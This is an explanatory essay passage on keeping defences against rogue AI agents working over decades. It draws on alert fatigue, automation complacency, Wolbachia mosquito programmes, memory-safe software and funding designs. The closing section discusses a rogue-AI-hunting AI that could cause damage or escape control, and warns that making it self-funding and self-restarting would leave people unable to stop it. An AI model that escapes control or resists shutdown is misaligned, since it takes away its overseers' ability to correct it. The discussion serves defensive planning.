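Faster detection can also create more work for people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with its model Claude Mythos Preview. By 22 May 2026 it had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, 75 of which had been patched. Many of the reports were recent, so more fixes were on the way, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Businesses using another Claude model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.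 Anthropic says this difference is largely because open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

### Alert fatigue and fading skills

When suppression succeeds, each alarm is less likely to be real. Suppose a detector checks a million programs a day, catches 99% of hostile ones and raises a false alarm for one harmless program in 1,000. If 100 of the programs are hostile, about one alarm in 11 is real. If suppression cuts that to one hostile program a day, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. The detector is as accurate as before, but the people checking its alarms now spend nearly all their time on false ones.

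Security teams already face this problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, describes how overloaded analysts silence whole categories of alerts, skim by severity and rely too heavily on the scores their tools assign, which leaves gaps that skilled attackers can exploit. The survey presents AI screening as a remedy. It could greatly reduce the number of alerts people have to read, but someone would still need to check the ones the AI dismisses.

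Automated factories leave their operators to watch the system and take over when it fails, and *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why that job is so hard. Even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Operators' skills also fade without practice, although the failures they have to handle tend to be unusual ones. And an automatic system can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

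Bainbridge also observed that former manual operators were running the automated plants of the time, and that later generations could not be expected to have those operators' skills. A defence against rogue AI might similarly do well for its first decade because its staff remember doing the work themselves, then fail badly after they leave.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on people who work with automated systems. These people became complacent when other tasks competed for their attention. This affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice or training did not remove it. According to a presentation hosted by NASA, more automation increases both the benefits when it works and the problems when it fails. The presentation recommends showing operators what the system is doing.

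Recent evidence of fading skills comes from medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22% of those they performed without AI afterwards. The two groups of patients were different, so lost skill may not explain the whole drop.

Automation could make lapses rarer but longer. An unchecked threat keeps multiplying, so a defence that fails a third as often but takes a year to repair instead of three months would allow far more growth overall.

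### How an automated defence could still lapse

An automated defence would stop if nobody paid for its computing, as happened to the contest systems. It could also lose its legal authority. Microsoft needed court orders to disable Trickbot's servers, and police need legal powers to delete malware from other people's computers. If those powers expired, the software could still find rogue agents but would no longer have permission to remove them.

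Owners might also switch a defence off if it makes too many mistakes. Chin and colleagues report that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for bug reports because AI-written submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers. A defence that deletes agents could do more harm than a bad bug report. If it shut down a hospital's scheduling agent by mistake, the hospital would have good reason to block it.

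A defence that keeps running can still become less effective as rogue agents change. If nobody updated it, it would catch a shrinking share of them while its running costs and activity reports stayed much the same.

One fault can also disable every copy of a defender at once. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates automatically, had four servers for looking up internet addresses. Its *2025.07.21 Complete API outage* (2025) reports that all four stopped answering outside queries after an upgrade to the last of them, and that this failure interrupted the service for almost eight hours. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Using defenders from several developers would limit such failures, but would cost more and require staff who understand each one.

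### Mosquito releases that can stop

Some measures need far less continuing effort than others. The best comparison comes from two ways of using *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside insect cells, against the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*. When a male with the bacterium mates with a female without it, her eggs don't hatch. A female that carries it can breed with either kind of male and passes it on to her young.

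In the replacement method, workers release both male and female mosquitoes with *Wolbachia*. Suppose the bacterium reduces a female's offspring by 20%. If a share p of males carry it, females without it lose a share p of their eggs. Once p exceeds 20%, females with *Wolbachia* have more surviving offspring than those without, so the bacterium spreads on its own and releases can stop. If they stop before that point, it dies out. The mosquitoes remain, but they are much less able to transmit dengue.

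In the suppression method, workers release only males. Fewer eggs hatch and the population shrinks, much as it does with sterile screwworm flies, but it can recover when releases end.

The table shows what happened after releases stopped. The first row comes from *Establishment of wMel Wolbachia in Aedes aegypti mosquitoes*, and the next two from *Long-Term Durability and Public Health Impact of City-Wide wMel Wolbachia Mosquito Releases* (Anders, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The Chinese results, for the related mosquito *Aedes albopictus*, come from *Ecological dynamics of field Aedes albopictus populations under Wolbachia-mediated suppression*, and the last row from *Releasing incompatible males drives strong suppression*.

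| Place | Mosquitoes released | After releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Queensland, Australia | Both sexes | *Wolbachia* levels stable for up to 8 years |
| Niterói, Brazil | Both sexes | *Wolbachia* in at least 95% of mosquitoes after 4 years |
| Rio de Janeiro, Brazil | Both sexes | *Wolbachia* fell sharply in six neighbourhoods after about 2.5 years |
| Dadaosha Island, China | Males only | Mosquitoes at half the level of an untreated site in the first year, no clear difference in the second |
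| Three sites in Queensland | Males only | 97%, 63% and 0% fewer mosquitoes than at an untreated site by late the next season |

In northern Queensland, releases of mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia* lasted 11 weeks on average. Ross, Robinson and colleagues (2022) report in *A decade of stability for wMel Wolbachia in natural Aedes aegypti populations* that *Wolbachia* was still stable in Cairns more than ten years after the first releases there.

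Both methods reduce dengue. In a randomised trial of replacement in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, treated areas had 77% less confirmed dengue and 86% less dengue that needed hospital care, according to *Proceedings of the 7th Asia Dengue Summit, June 2024*. In Niterói, reported dengue after the releases was 89% lower than in the ten years before. Dengue varies greatly from year to year, which weakens a before-and-after comparison. But in the record epidemic of 2024, Niterói had 374 cases per 100,000 people, compared with 1,884 in its state.

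A randomised trial in Singapore tested whether releasing male mosquitoes infected with *Wolbachia* reduces dengue. In *Impact of Wolbachia-mediated incompatible and sterile insect techniques on dengue incidence* (2026), Chang, Lim and colleagues report about 11 dengue cases per 100,000 residents a month in treated areas, against 37 in untreated ones. Workers released one to six males per resident twice a week, or roughly 0.8 to 4.7 million mosquitoes a week for the 393,000 residents of the treated areas. In *Combating dengue using male Wolbachia-infected mosquitoes* (2026), Lim, Lee and colleagues warn that the method needs steady investment and experienced staff, and that short grants rarely suit it.

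Replacement still needs some monitoring. In Malaysia, *Wolbachia* levels fluctuated at two sites after releases ended, probably because mosquitoes without the bacterium arrived from outside. Levels recovered quickly when releases resumed, according to *Establishment of Wolbachia Strain wAlbB in Malaysian Populations of Aedes aegypti*. Anders and colleagues note that cities struggle to finance the initial releases, even where the method would save money in the long run.

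### Computer defences that need less upkeep

The closest computer equivalents are protections built into a product, such as Microsoft's default block on Office macros. Anthropic recommends stricter default settings and logins that require more than a password, which improve security without depending on any single patch arriving in time.

Programmers can also prevent whole classes of flaws. Many serious attacks exploit programs that read or write the wrong part of a computer's memory. Memory-safe languages such as Rust automatically block most of these errors, so nobody has to keep searching the code for the errors its language rules out. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's security flaws to 24% in about five years, as its programmers wrote more new code in memory-safe languages.

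These protections spread as people replace old code and machines. Replacement can be slow, but Asghari and colleagues found that Conficker clean-up seemed even slower than the replacement of computers running Windows XP. A secure product does not drive out insecure competitors the way *Wolbachia* does, so old devices can remain vulnerable for many years.

Secure software would make it harder for rogue agents to break into computers. It would do little to stop them from renting computers, so cloud companies would have to keep checking their customers, even if software did most of the checking.

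### Designs meant to survive neglect

An endowment would replace annual budget decisions with investment income. At a 3% return after inflation, a programme that costs $40 million a year, as the CVE catalogue does, would need an endowment of about $1.3 billion. Some universities and charities have lived on endowments for centuries, but people tend to forget the endowments that ran out. The income also would not automatically grow with the threat. An endowment that covered the cost of analysing software flaws in 2020 could have been far too small by 2025, after the number of reported flaws surged.

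Legal duties move the cost to companies and their customers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of connected products to supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Its main duties had not taken effect by late 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work. Many devices will outlast the required update period, and regulators need their own inspectors to enforce the rules.

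Automatic funding triggers release money when a measured threat passes a set level. The World Bank created such a fund for pandemics in 2017. Its conditions were so strict that about $196 million for COVID-19 became available only in April 2020, nearly three months after the WHO had declared an international emergency. A trigger based on the number of rogue agents detected would also fail to release money if detection had failed. A safer trigger would release money when the number of searches falls as well as when the number of detected agents rises.

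Regular drills address fading skills most directly. In March 2026 Let's Encrypt listed a simulation of mass certificate withdrawal. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that identifying the attacker was a key need. Such exercises show where plans are weak but are not evidence that a real response would succeed. Bainbridge notes that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice.

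Planting harmless test agents would check the software as well as the staff. If a detector found all 20 test agents, its true detection rate would probably be at least 86%, because a detector with a lower rate would find all 20 less than 5% of the time. That result would make a low count of real agents more believable, provided the test agents were as hard to find as real ones. The work would take staff time every year, so it would also need protected funding.

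### A powerful defence without supervision

The most ambitious proposal is an AI that hunts rogue AI across the internet. In a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer considers this more targeted than shutting down large parts of the internet, but still speculative. The defensive AI might not work against a sophisticated opponent, and it could cause unintended damage or escape control itself.

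Protecting such a system from neglect would make that danger worse. If it had its own income, permanent legal authority and the ability to restart itself, budget cuts could not stop it, but people might also be unable to stop it after a serious mistake. It would have several features that make a rogue AI population hard to remove.

Governments could reduce the risk by funding detection permanently while making the power to delete or disable other people's systems expire every year unless officials renewed it. If interest faded, the defence would stop attacking but keep reporting what it found. However, officials could forget to renew the power during a quiet period, and surviving agents could then spread until someone read the reports and acted.
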